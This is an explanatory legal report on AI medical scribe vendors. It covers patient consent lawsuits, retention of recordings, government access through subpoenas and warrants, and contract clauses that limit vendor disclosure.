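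Excluding a recording from the designated record set restricts the patient's access more than the government's until the clinic or vendor deletes it. Patients have a HIPAA right to see and correct only the records in that set, but HIPAA's disclosure rules cover all protected health information. The exceptions that allow disclosure to law enforcement therefore apply to a recording whether or not it is in the chart.

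Suppose the warehouse worker's doctor asks, "Do you ever sell the pills?", and the transcript attributes the words "I sell the pills" to the patient. If the clinic has validly excluded recordings and transcripts from the designated record set, the patient has no right under HIPAA to hear the audio or correct the error, but a grand jury can subpoena both the recording and the transcript. The right to an accounting of disclosures covers PHI outside the set, so the patient could learn that prosecutors had the recording and still have no right to a copy from the clinic. If prosecutors charged him, the rules of criminal procedure would normally entitle him to his own recorded statements, but the transcript might already have helped them decide to charge him.

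The medical associations also want to protect recordings from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit demands evidence from the other. The court's ruling on patient access does not establish that protection. A party can generally demand relevant material that the other side controls, whether or not it is in the chart, unless a privilege covers it. The comparison with handwritten notes does not help the associations much, since courts often order doctors to produce handwritten notes that still exist. If Raphael sued her doctor for abandoning her care, she could probably demand the same recording that the clinic was allowed to withhold from her as a patient.

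The associations have a better argument for protecting recordings that a clinic makes part of a formal peer review, because many states shield such reviews from discovery in malpractice cases. That protection normally covers the review but not the original evidence of what happened in the exam room. It also does little to protect a clinic from a federal grand jury, which is not bound by state peer-review laws.

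### The California suits over Abridge

HIPAA does not require a clinic to get a patient's consent before it uses a scribe vendor with a proper business associate agreement (BAA). Consent requirements come mainly from state recording laws. California requires every party's consent to record a confidential conversation. *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, counts 11 states with such a rule.

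Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in state court on November 26, 2025. Abridge (2025) had announced that April that Sharp was adopting its scribe throughout the organization. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports Saucedo's claim that he learned of the recording only when he read the notes of a July appointment. The notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he denies. He claims Abridge inserted such statements automatically.

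According to Saucedo, the clinic apologized when he complained and acknowledged that it had recorded him. It also allegedly told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint* adds that he was allegedly told the audio could not be removed immediately. He wants damages, corrected records and an order barring Sharp from using the tool without proper consent.

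The suit estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so Sharp would be liable for $500 million if it unlawfully recorded 100,000 patients once each. That figure assumes none of them consented, which nobody has shown. Sharp told Sisson (*Does AI belong in the exam room?*) that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities but that it could not comment on pending litigation.

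Christina Washington and two other patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two California health systems, in federal court on April 8, 2026. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that doctors recorded the patients with Abridge during visits in the previous six months without clear notice or consent. The patients also allege that the health systems gave doctors no standard script for asking permission and provided no reliable light or sound to show when a visit was being recorded.

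The complaint alleges "upon information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge, that Abridge kept the recordings for "defined periods of time" and that people could access them for quality checks, troubleshooting and model improvement. It does not specify how many days. The patients also say they had no reliable way to stop the processing or have the recordings deleted.

Besides claims for unfair competition and intrusion on privacy, the patients rely on three statutes:

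| Law | What it forbids | Damages the patients cite |
|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code section 632 | Recording a confidential conversation without every party's consent | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is greater |
| California's medical privacy act | Disclosing medical information without a valid authorization; releasing it negligently | $1,000 without proof of harm, plus any actual loss |
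| Federal Wiretap Act | Intentionally intercepting a conversation | Up to $10,000 |

The claim under section 632 looks the strongest because the patients would not have to prove that anyone misused the recordings. The hospitals could defend themselves by showing that doctors asked to record and patients agreed. Such evidence could also prevent a class action, since a judge might have to examine what each doctor said in thousands of visits. To avoid this problem, the patients argue that every visit had the same defect, the lack of a system-wide consent procedure.

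The medical privacy claim is harder to win, because Abridge drafts notes, which seems to fit the act's allowance for companies that process medical data. In *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a case about a stolen computer holding the records of about four million patients, a California appeals court also held that patients could not recover the $1,000 without showing that an unauthorized person had actually viewed their information. The new complaint alleges only that people associated with Abridge "had the ability" to access the recordings.

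The federal claim faces a different obstacle because the Wiretap Act normally requires only one party's consent, and the doctor who turned on the scribe consented. The patients would need to show that the hospitals intercepted the conversation in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong.

The Sharp case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. That month, Alston & Bird described the Sutter case as in an early stage and said the allegations had not been tested on the merits. The claims of missing consent in both cases are therefore the patients' allegations, not court findings.

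Patients have since sued in other states. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that an Ohio parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital, where two of the parent's children had received care, including mental health care. The parent alleges that Abridge used children's recorded visits to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

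### When the vendor counts as a third party

Abridge is not a defendant in the Sutter case, although the complaint relies heavily on its role. Patients suing a vendor for eavesdropping in California often use section 631 of the Penal Code, an older wiretapping provision. Under section 631, a participant cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation, so these cases depend on whether the vendor is an outsider or merely the clinic's tool.

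Judges have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is a third party to a conversation. Under the extension test, a vendor is treated as the clinic's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* and let claims under sections 631 and 632 go forward. Another federal judge had used the same test earlier that year in *Ambriz v. Google*, which concerned software that assists with customer-service calls.

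Under the capability test, if a scribe vendor's contract lets it use recordings to develop its products, a patient can argue that the vendor is a third party without proving that it trained a model on anyone's visit. A vendor whose contract only lets it draft the clinic's notes has a much better defense. The extension test would require evidence of what the vendor did with the recordings, which patients rarely have at the start of a case.

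Abridge said in 2020 that it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from patients who had consented. Sisson could not establish whether Abridge also trains on the recordings its customers send, and the company did not respond to a request for comment.

Section 631 may not cover every recorded visit. Its drafters had telephone and telegraph lines in mind, and two people talking in an exam room are not using a wire, although the phone recording them is. Section 631 fits telehealth visits more easily. Section 632 expressly covers face-to-face conversations and applies to the clinic's own recording, so the patients suing Sutter could succeed under it without winning the argument about third parties.

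Contract terms that give a vendor broad rights in the data can expose it to patients' lawsuits. They also weaken its basis for insisting on a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, which can make its recordings easier for investigators to obtain.

### Whether prosecutors can use an unlawful recording

Investigators can demand a recording even if the clinic made it without the patient's consent. Section 632 bars courts from admitting unlawful recordings, except to prove a violation of the section. But in *People v. Guzman* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that this ban no longer applies in criminal cases, because voters amended the state constitution in 1982 to admit relevant evidence. The ban can still help a patient in a state civil case or a licensing hearing. Federal courts generally apply federal rules of evidence in criminal trials, and the federal Wiretap Act's ban on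 using unlawful recordings as evidence would rarely help a patient whose doctor consented to the recording.

A prosecutor could cite a false statement of consent in a patient's chart as evidence that the patient knowingly shared the conversation with a company, which would weaken the argument that the Fourth Amendment protects the recording. The patient would then have to disprove the statement, possibly after the vendor had deleted the audio. If Saucedo is right that the software inserted such statements automatically, other charts may contain them too.

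### What patients hear before they agree

If a patient declines a scribe, investigators can request only the doctor's note, so the consent conversation is the patient's best opportunity to limit what the government can obtain. That conversation can be very short. Abridge suggests that doctors describe "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note" and ask if that is okay. This wording does not mention an outside company, its servers or how long it keeps the audio.

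Patients who look for those details may not find them. Abridge's privacy policy refers patients to their provider's privacy notice. Sisson found that the notice on Sharp's website was dated April 14, 2003, the day most clinics first had to comply with HIPAA's Privacy Rule. UC San Diego Health, which uses a scribe called Nabla, has a stricter procedure that requires written consent every year and verbal consent at each visit from everyone in the room.

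Patients appear less willing to be recorded when they learn how their data is stored and that companies can access it. Becker's Hospital Review describes a 2024 study of 18 clinicians and 103 patients in a pilot of ambient scribes. About 82% of the patients would have agreed after a basic explanation, but only about 55% after learning about the AI's features, data storage and corporate access. The sample was small and the study measured patients' intentions, so the figures may not predict how they would answer a doctor waiting to start the visit. But even a smaller drop would mean that many patients now agree to recordings they would refuse if they knew more.

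Clinicians can only pass on what their employers tell them. Kaiser told the San Diego Union-Tribune that its care teams must ask patients, and anyone with them, for permission. But Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker who treats Kaiser patients remotely in Southern California, told The Markup that Kaiser refused her requests to explain its privacy safeguards further. She recalled a supervisor telling a colleague who raised concerns that sharing personal beliefs about AI at work was "unprofessional."

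Some therapists may also feel they have little choice about using the scribe. Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland social worker, does not use Abridge but represents colleagues in disciplinary investigations over late paperwork. She said managers often recommend Abridge in those cases to save time and avoid further discipline, which she considers coercive. She is a union negotiator with an interest in the dispute, and her account does not show how common the practice is. If her account is accurate, therapists under that pressure have a reason to keep the consent conversation short.

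Little evidence shows whether recording changes what patients say. UTHealth Houston's *Does Being Recorded Change the Conversation?* argues that some patients may agree to a scribe and then hold back information. Its example is a patient who says "I've missed a few doses" instead of explaining that he lost his job and stopped taking a drug he could not afford. The essay offers no data and notes that clinics cannot easily measure information that patients never share.

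Researchers could compare how often doctors learn about drug use or domestic violence in visits with and without a scribe. They could not rely on the notes alone, because a scribe may write down remarks that a busy doctor would leave out, so recorded disclosures could rise even if patients were telling their doctors less. A more reliable study would randomly choose which visits to record and ask patients afterward, in confidence, what they kept back.

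## Retention, encryption and on-device processing

A vendor cannot hand over audio it has erased, so investigators' access depends partly on how long the vendor keeps each recording. Among the products compared here, that period ranges from seconds to six years.

### What each product keeps

Dragon Copilot, the Microsoft product that now includes DAX Copilot, keeps audio and transcripts for up to 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*. It keeps clinicians' own dictation for 180 days to adapt to their voices. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* says both that the company does not retain audio after processing and that it retains audio for up to 90 days. Most likely, the audio stays on Microsoft's servers but nurses cannot play it. Nurses can open the transcript only during their current shift, but the government could still obtain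 the conversation with a warrant for the rest of the 90 days.

Abridge gives no retention period in its terms for clinicians or on its public security page, so patients depend on what their hospital tells them. UC Davis Health, a California health system, promises in *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* to delete recordings after 30 days. CPCMG, a pediatric group, keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days in case it needs to check quality, then deletes them. A Kaiser spokesperson said in an article carried by LAist that Kaiser keeps its Abridge recordings for no more than 14 days. These differences suggest that each customer can negotiate or choose its own period.

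Epic now sells its own scribe, AI Charting. Its first customer, the Wisconsin health cooperative GHC-SCW, announced the tool in *New Epic Artificial Intelligence Tool Transforms the Health Care Experience* (2026). The cooperative promises that recordings stay in secure storage "for a limited time" and are not used to train AI models, but it does not say how many days they are kept. Epic did not mention retention in its own announcement.

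Baudelaire (2023) explains in *All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* that Nabla's software processes the conversation in small pieces and discards each one, so a full recording never exists on its servers. Nabla keeps transcripts and notes for 14 days unless the customer changes the setting. It now describes not storing audio as its default, which leaves room for exceptions.

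Heidi Health also discards audio once it has a transcript, but it keeps transcripts and notes until the clinician deletes them or turns on automatic deletion. If a doctor does neither, Heidi could accumulate years of verbatim conversations while truthfully advertising that it stores no audio.

Commure's *Data Retention Policy* sets the longest period, six years for audio, transcripts and the notes drafted from them.

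| Product | Audio | Transcript | Draft note | De-identified copy | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Copilot | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Used to improve the product; period not stated | Microsoft's cloud |
| Abridge | 14 days at Kaiser, 30 at UC Davis and CPCMG | 30 days at CPCMG | Not stated | May be used for research and development; period not stated | Not stated |
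| Epic AI Charting | "A limited time" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nabla | Not stored by default | 14 days by default, then 7 in backups | Same as transcript | Kept permanently if a doctor sends it as feedback | Google's US servers for US customers |
| Heidi | Discarded after transcription | Until the clinician deletes it | Same as transcript | Not stated | US servers for US customers |
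| Commure Scribe | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years | Not stated | Not stated |

### How many recordings a demand can reach

The number of recordings a vendor holds is roughly the number it receives each day multiplied by the average number of days it keeps them. For a health system that records 1,000 visits every day, the totals are:

| Retention | Recordings held on any day |
|---|---|
| Deleted when the doctor signs, two hours later on average | About 80 |
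| 7 days | 7,000 |
| 14 days | 14,000 |
| 30 days | 30,000 |
| 90 days | 90,000 |
| 6 years | About 2.2 million |

A system that closes on weekends would hold fewer recordings, about 21,000 under 30-day retention. Deletion at signing also depends on how promptly doctors sign their notes. If 5% of notes sit unsigned for a week, those alone add 350 recordings.

Investigators who want the recording of one patient's visit have to request it before the vendor's retention period ends. If police learn of the warehouse worker's visit three months later, a vendor with 30-day retention would have only its logs, while one with six-year retention would still have everything that was said. Billing investigations often start from claims an insurer has already paid, so even with a 30-day limit, many of the relevant recordings would be deleted before investigators asked for them.

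Short retention protects patients much less against an investigator who acts quickly. Prosecutors can send a preservation request under the Stored Communications Act that requires a vendor to keep whatever records exist that day, and a subpoena for everything the vendor holds would collect 30,000 patients' conversations from this one customer.

### Where deleted recordings survive

Deleting a file from the application usually leaves a copy in the backups for a while. Nabla's backups expire seven days after the main copy, so a transcript can last up to 21 days. CarePilot, a smaller scribe company, keeps backups for 14 days after deletion, although it erases any stored audio within 24 hours and cannot restore it from backups. Athelas' *Scribe Retention Policy* lets a practice choose a limit as short as one day, but the software erases expired files only in a nightly cleanup, so a file can remain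 slightly past its limit.

When a clinician deletes a visit in Commure's scribe, it disappears from the account, but Commure keeps an encrypted copy for the rest of its six-year retention period, which authorized staff can open for legal and audit purposes. Commure attributes this to data retention regulations. However, HIPAA's six-year rule covers compliance documents such as policies and does not set how long clinics must keep medical records. State rules on medical records vary, as Thompson Coburn notes, and it is doubtful that most of them cover a scribe's audio. Abridge says that clinicians can delete a recording at any time, that nobody can recover it, and that an unfinished note is deleted with it.

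Copies also accumulate outside the main system:

- Heidi's mobile app keeps audio on the phone when the doctor is offline, until the phone can upload it.
- Doctors who use Nabla can attach a transcript to their feedback, and Nabla keeps a masked version permanently.
- At the University of Oklahoma, a doctor's edits to an Abridge draft go back to the vendor, according to the University of Oklahoma's *Health and Tulsa Campuses*.

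The language-model provider may hold the largest hidden store of conversations. OpenAI, for example, normally waits 30 days before deleting text that other companies' software sends it. If a scribe vendor erased everything at signing but sent its transcripts to a provider on those terms, the vendor would hold about 80 of the health system's conversations and the provider about 30,000.

A legal hold, the duty to preserve data for a lawsuit or investigation, overrides all of these schedules. It generally begins when an organization receives a demand or can reasonably expect one. In *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advises clinics to write holds into their scribe policies, to cover audio and other source material, and to weigh short retention periods against any duty to keep the files. Failing to do so risks spoliation, the loss of evidence that a party should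 have kept.

Legal holds are easy to get wrong when a vendor handles deletion. If the clinic's lawyer tells only the records department, the vendor's software will keep erasing files. If the vendor cannot freeze one patient's recording separately, it may have to turn off deletion for the whole customer. A hold meant for one visit would then save 365,000 recordings in a year, and a later subpoena could reach any of them.

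### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep data that its users had deleted. The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting had sued the company over its use of their articles. They alleged, among other things, that people were using ChatGPT to read articles without paying, and they wanted the logs of its answers as evidence. They also argued that people who did this would be more likely to delete their chats.

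Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounted that in January she had refused a request for wholesale preservation and asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted erased. When the publishers asked again, OpenAI still had not said whether it would set those chats aside without a court order. On May 13 she directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later she denied OpenAI's motion to reconsider.

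OpenAI (2025), which normally purges deleted chats within 30 days, took its objection to the preservation order to the district judge on June 3. The company argued that the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more copied articles than the tens of billions of chats it had kept, and that compliance would take months of engineering work. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

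The two sides agreed to end the duty in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The court approved the agreement on October 9, releasing OpenAI from saving new data as of September 26, except for the logs of accounts linked to a list of websites that the publishers named. OpenAI must also continue to preserve the logs it had already saved, apart from those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

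In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The logs predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected text, so they are not necessarily the deleted ones.

OpenAI told the court that the order directly affected two services, consumer ChatGPT and the API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. It listed health care among the API's uses and offers business associate agreements (BAAs) to customers who need them. If a scribe vendor sent transcripts through the API on ordinary terms, OpenAI could therefore have had to preserve patients' words for a newspaper's copyright case. The clinics and patients would not have been parties to the case and might never have known about it.

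The duty to save new data lasted 136 days. If it had covered the health system's transcripts, OpenAI would have saved about 136,000 of them in addition to the usual 30,000 in its logs. The order gave no government agency access to data, but a prosecutor with a valid warrant, or in some cases a subpoena, can obtain data that a company keeps for a lawsuit.

### Deleting after a demand arrives

Deletion that was routine can become a crime once a subpoena arrives. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The section also covers records destroyed "in contemplation of" an investigation, so a clinic that hears agents are coming cannot erase its recordings before they arrive. Section 1512(c) separately punishes people who corruptly destroy records to keep them out of an official proceeding, including a federal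 grand jury proceeding.

These crimes depend on intent, and an ordinary deletion schedule is lawful. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned an accounting firm's conviction over the shredding of documents about its client Enron because the trial judge had not required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court noted that businesses commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers may ordinarily tell employees to follow them. Section 1519, which Congress passed after the Enron shredding, applies even when no proceeding is pending.

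A clinic that adopts seven-day deletion when it first buys a scribe is in a strong legal position, but cutting the period from 30 days to seven in the week after a subpoena gives prosecutors evidence that the clinic intended to destroy records. The vendor's logs would normally show who changed the setting and when.

If a clinic receives a subpoena on day 10 and forgets to stop the automatic deletion scheduled for day 30, it probably hasn't committed a crime, because it didn't intend to obstruct. But a judge could still hold the clinic in contempt or impose other penalties. In federal lawsuits, a judge who finds that a party meant to deprive its opponent of electronic evidence can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable.

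Heidi Health tells clinicians in *This is your safe space* that it must comply if their notes are still in its system when a subpoena arrives, and that it cannot retrieve notes they have deleted. This is accurate but omits that a clinician who deletes a note after learning of the subpoena may be committing a crime.

### Designs that leave less to hand over

Erasing audio as soon as the software has transcribed it puts the recording beyond the reach of any later demand, including a warrant. This protects the patient's voice and the noises in the room but not the words, so the transcript of the visit for back pain would still contain the brother's name and the roommate's immigration status. Only if the transcript is erased too would the vendor hold no more than a draft note. Investigators would then have to rely on the signed note, the logs and the memories of the people in the room. To capture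 future visits, they would generally need a wiretap order or someone in the room who agreed to record, and a federal wiretap order is much harder to get than a subpoena.

**Zero retention at the model provider** means that the provider processes the text and stores nothing afterward, which leaves prosecutors one fewer company to approach. OpenAI offers this to API customers on request, and Nabla has agreements that opt it out of data retention at every service it uses to process patient data. Zero retention also gives some protection against orders like Wang's, which covered data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, because a provider that never stores a request has nothing to delete. The protection covers only the provider, and the vendor may still keep its own transcript for weeks.

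Encryption protects a recording from the government only if the company that receives the demand cannot decrypt it. Nearly every vendor encrypts stored files, but the vendor usually holds the key and can produce readable copies. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot lets customers supply their own key, but in such arrangements the service still uses the key to open files, so Microsoft could probably read a recording while the key was active. The customer can make the files unreadable by withdrawing the key, but doing so to defeat a subpoena could be obstruction, just as deleting them could.

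Records are better protected when only the clinic holds the encryption key. A cloud host served with a warrant could then produce only scrambled data. Investigators could still subpoena the clinic for the readable file, but the clinic would have a chance to object. A scribe vendor cannot use this design while it drafts the note, because its software needs to process the words. The design suits a cloud host, or an archive that the clinic keeps after the vendor has finished.

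Under HHS's cloud computing guidance, a cloud host that stores only encrypted protected health information and has no key is still a business associate, so it must protect the files from loss and tampering.

Processing recordings on the clinic's own device gives the strongest protection against demands to outside companies. Eir Scribe's *Privacy and data handling* (2026) describes a local mode in which the app downloads its models and then transcribes and drafts on the device. If no recording leaves the clinic, a subpoena to the vendor produces nothing about patients, so investigators have to go to the clinic instead. The vendor is also normally not a business associate, because it never handles PHI. But unless a clinic switches to local mode, Eir sends recordings to servers in Sweden, where its processing partner transcribes them.

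Local storage also has legal drawbacks. The Stored Communications Act does not cover a clinic's own computers, so a patient cannot argue that the Act requires a warrant. Officers with a search warrant can take the phone or laptop, which may also hold records of other patients' visits. A clinic that processes recordings locally therefore needs automatic deletion as much as a vendor does.

Accuracy is the other concern. Phones and laptops can run only much smaller models than data centers can, and smaller models tend to miss or invent more details. A clinic considering the switch could run its cloud scribe and the local one on the same recordings, with patients' consent, and have doctors count wrong drugs, wrong doses, missing negatives and remarks credited to the wrong speaker. An average word-error rate would not be enough, because it would count writing "cocaine use" for "no cocaine use"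 as a one-word error.

Pausing the recorder is the only one of these measures that a patient can request during the visit. UC Davis tells patients that a clinician can pause Abridge for parts of the conversation they don't want recorded. No demand to any company can produce a recording of those parts, because none exists. The doctor can still write what was said in the note or be called to testify about it. Pausing also depends on someone remembering to do it. If a nurse forgets to stop Dragon Copilot, it can keep recording for up to 120 minutes, long enough to capture the next patient.

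### Why speech is hard to de-identify

A vendor may keep a properly de-identified recording or transcript indefinitely, but it must first remove voice prints, the measurable patterns that distinguish one speaker from another. Removing names from the audio is not enough, because police could still compare the patient's voice with a suspect's voicemail.

A transcript doesn't contain the patient's voice, but its text can still identify them through details that no list of identifiers anticipates. Nabla masks names, dates, phone numbers and similar details in the feedback it keeps, so it removes the name from "My name is Clément." Software that searches for names and numbers may miss a sentence like "I'm the only midwife on the island." To cover such cases, HIPAA's Safe Harbor method also requires the removal of any other unique identifying characteristic, and a company can't use the method if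 it knows that the remaining information could identify the patient.

The list also covers only identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The brother who supplied the oxycodone is a relative, so his name has to be removed. The warehouse worker's coworker, whom police suspect of selling pills, is in none of these groups, so a transcript that names him could arguably still satisfy the list.

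Small error rates add up across many visits. Suppose software catches 99% of identifiers and a typical transcript contains ten. If the errors are independent, the software would catch all ten in about 90% of transcripts (0.99^10). Roughly one transcript in ten would still contain an identifier, or nearly 100 a day for a health system that records 1,000 visits a day.

Vendors also describe these copies in terms that differ in meaning. Microsoft says it de-identifies or pseudonymizes Dragon Copilot data before using it to improve its models. Pseudonymized data usually has codes in place of names, and anyone with the matching table can restore the names, so the data may still be PHI. In the nurses' FAQ, Microsoft says that it anonymizes data within 90 days, and that selected employees may see recordings or transcripts to resolve support requests or check accuracy while improving its models.

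A vendor could give a detective a properly de-identified file without a subpoena, unless a contract or state law prevented it. The disclosure would not appear in any accounting to patients. A detective who already had the signed note could then search the transcripts for a visit with the same complaint, medication and unusual details. Under HIPAA, the record would become PHI again if the clinic or its vendor re-identified it, but HIPAA does not bind a police officer who re-identifies it.

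### The case for keeping audio

Every deletion also destroys evidence that could help a patient or doctor. The audio's most immediate use is correcting the draft, including remarks that the software credited to the wrong speaker. Deleting the audio within seconds leaves the doctor's memory as the only check, and doctors who sign notes in the evening may have seen 20 other patients since the visit.

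Recordings can also protect doctors. If a patient claims that nobody mentioned a drug's risks, the audio could show that the doctor carefully warned them. In a fraud investigation, it could show that a visit billed as 25 minutes lasted 25 minutes. Patients may want the audio too, as Raphael did in Washington State.

But the usual retention periods do not fit these purposes well. Patients typically have two or three years to bring a malpractice suit, and auditors often question claims more than a year old. A clinic that keeps audio for 30 days will rarely have it when a suit or audit begins, but still holds 30,000 recordings that a prosecutor could demand. Thirty days makes sense for checking errors and handling prompt complaints. To defend against lawsuits, a clinic would have to keep audio for years, as Commure does, and accept that investigators and patients' lawyers could demand it throughout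 that time. Foley & Lardner also warns that someone has to pay to review retained recordings in an audit or lawsuit.

A clinic could instead delete most recordings within days and keep only those from visits that led to an injury, a complaint or a dispute over the note. It would need written criteria that apply whether a recording helps or hurts the clinic, since keeping only the favorable ones would look like concealment. The clinic could also give the patient a copy before deleting its own. HIPAA would not protect that copy, and police could seek it from the patient, but the patient would know about the demand and could contest it.

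## What a contract with the vendor can and cannot do

Clinics set retention periods, and most other limits on a vendor, by contract. No private contract defeats a valid subpoena or warrant. A vendor that had promised never to disclose a recording would still have to hand it over or risk contempt. But a contract can bar the vendor from volunteering recordings, give the clinic time to react, and bring in someone willing to object before the vendor complies.

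### What HIPAA requires and what it leaves open

HHS published a sample business associate agreement (BAA) in January 2013 and still offers it. Clinics and vendors can use other wording, but every BAA must do ten things:

1. State what the vendor may and must do with PHI.
2. Forbid any other use or disclosure unless the law requires it.
3. Require safeguards, including those in the Security Rule.
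4. Make the vendor report uses and disclosures that the contract does not allow, including breaches.
5. Make the vendor supply what the clinic needs to give patients copies, corrections and accountings of disclosures.
6. Hold the vendor to the Privacy Rule when it carries out the clinic's own duties.
7. Open the vendor's books to HHS.
8. Make the vendor return or destroy PHI when the contract ends, if feasible.
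9. Bind subcontractors to the same restrictions.
10. Let the clinic end the contract over a material violation.

None of these terms specifically addresses government demands. A clinic that copied HHS's sample word for word would have no right to hear about a subpoena before the vendor answered it, and the vendor would have no duty to object or to refer investigators to the clinic. The sample also doesn't limit how long the vendor can keep recordings while the contract is in force.

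HHS suggests that the first term either list specific permitted uses or refer to the services the vendor provides. Neither version would let the vendor voluntarily help a detective.

Lathrop GPM's *Business Associate Agreement Checklist* (2024) lists two optional provisions, one for the vendor's own management and administration and one for combining data from several clinics. HHS's wording for the first lets a vendor disclose PHI if the recipient promises to keep it confidential and report any leak. That would cover disclosure to the vendor's accountant, but a detective is unlikely to agree to those terms.

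### What three companies promise

The large cloud companies make their promises about government demands in their general customer terms, so a clinic that reads only the BAA will miss them. Microsoft's *HIPAA Business Associate Agreement* (2021) allows disclosures that are "Required by Law". The useful promises are in a separate data protection addendum, which covers all Microsoft products except those it lists as exceptions (Microsoft, 2025). Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), makes a shorter promise in its standard customer agreement.

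Abridge's public *Business Associate Agreement* applies to clinicians who accept its terms online. Hospitals can sign their own master agreements, which may be stricter, with the company.

| Subject | Microsoft | AWS | Abridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to government | Only if "required by law" | Only to comply with the law or "a binding order" | If "Required by Law" |
| Notice to the customer | Prompt, with a copy of the demand, unless the law forbids it | Yes, unless it would break the law or an order | None promised in the BAA |
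| Sending investigators to the customer | "Will attempt to redirect" | None promised | None promised |
| Duty to object | Only for data under European privacy law | None promised | None promised |
| Using data to improve products | Allowed to improve the service; not to create new products without instructions | Only as needed to run the service or obey the law | May de-identify PHI |
| After the contract ends | Deletes within 180 days | Customer has 30 days to retrieve its data | Returns or destroys PHI, with a broad exception |

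Microsoft's terms are the strongest of the three on government demands. They stay fixed for the length of a subscription, so a clinic needs to check the edition that applied when it last renewed. Microsoft issued the latest edition in November 2026.

Abridge's terms for clinicians contain a better notice clause than its BAA, but the clause may not cover patient information. If the law requires disclosure of "Confidential Information", Abridge promises written notice first, a chance to intervene and full cooperation. The definition covers information about the other party's "business or operations", and its examples include trade secrets and pricing. A clinic could argue that recorded visits are part of its operations, but adding the words "including patient recordings and transcripts" to the definition would be much safer.

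### Nine clauses against four demands

Suppose police want the warehouse worker's recording from the vendor. The table shows what each clause would achieve, assuming the vendor still has the file and keeps its promises.

| Clause | Phone request | Administrative subpoena | Grand jury subpoena | Warrant with a nondisclosure order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary disclosure | Vendor must refuse | Vendor must check that a court could enforce it | No effect on a valid subpoena | No effect |
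| Prompt notice | Clinic learns of police interest | Clinic can act before the deadline | Same | Nothing until the order ends |
| Redirection | Detective has to ask the clinic | Agency may agree to ask the clinic | Prosecutors may agree | Very unlikely to work |
| Objection | Unnecessary, since the vendor can refuse | Can make the agency go to a judge | Vendor asks a judge to quash or narrow it | Vendor can contest the secrecy, and sometimes the scope |
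| Same terms for subcontractors | Cloud host must refuse too | Notice can travel back to the clinic | Same | The host may be unable to tell even the vendor |
| Deletion with proof | Nothing left after the deadline | Same | Same | Same |
| No training or de-identification | No de-identified copy to give away | Fewer copies; a better argument for a warrant | Same | Fewer copies |
| Storage location | No effect | Very little | Very little | Very little |
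| Part 2 promise | Vendor releases and confirms nothing | Vendor resists without an authorizing court order | Same | Vendor asks the judge to apply Part 2 |

### Ending the vendor's discretion

HIPAA already bars most vendors from giving patient records to a detective who simply asks, so a contractual ban on voluntary disclosure adds most where HIPAA does not apply. The vendor may hold de-identified transcripts and records of when each clinician used the scribe, and the clause should cover both. Whether it does depends on how the contract defines the data. Microsoft's promise covers all data it handles for a customer, including pseudonymized data. Heidi's *Master of Service Agreement* excludes de-identified data and usage data from "Customer Data", so a promise about Customer Data alone would not cover either.

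Abridge's clinician terms reserve a right to "cooperate with law enforcement authorities to prosecute users who violate the law", and the users here are clinicians. The BAA still restricts patients' information, but the company could probably tell investigators about a doctor's account without a subpoena, unless another law prevented it.

The ban needs exceptions. A vendor employee who hears a threat in a recording should have a number at the clinic to call at any hour. Courts may refuse to enforce a contract that stops someone from reporting fraud, so the clause should leave employees free to report invented visits to an oversight agency.

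### Notice and redirection

A notice clause helps only if the notice arrives in time. Abridge gives itself ten business days to report disclosures that its BAA does not allow. If a vendor took that long to pass on a subpoena with a 14-day deadline, the clinic would hear about it on the last day. Microsoft's term, "promptly", is better but sets no deadline. A two-business-day limit would leave the clinic about ten days to find a lawyer, warn the patient and negotiate with the prosecutor.

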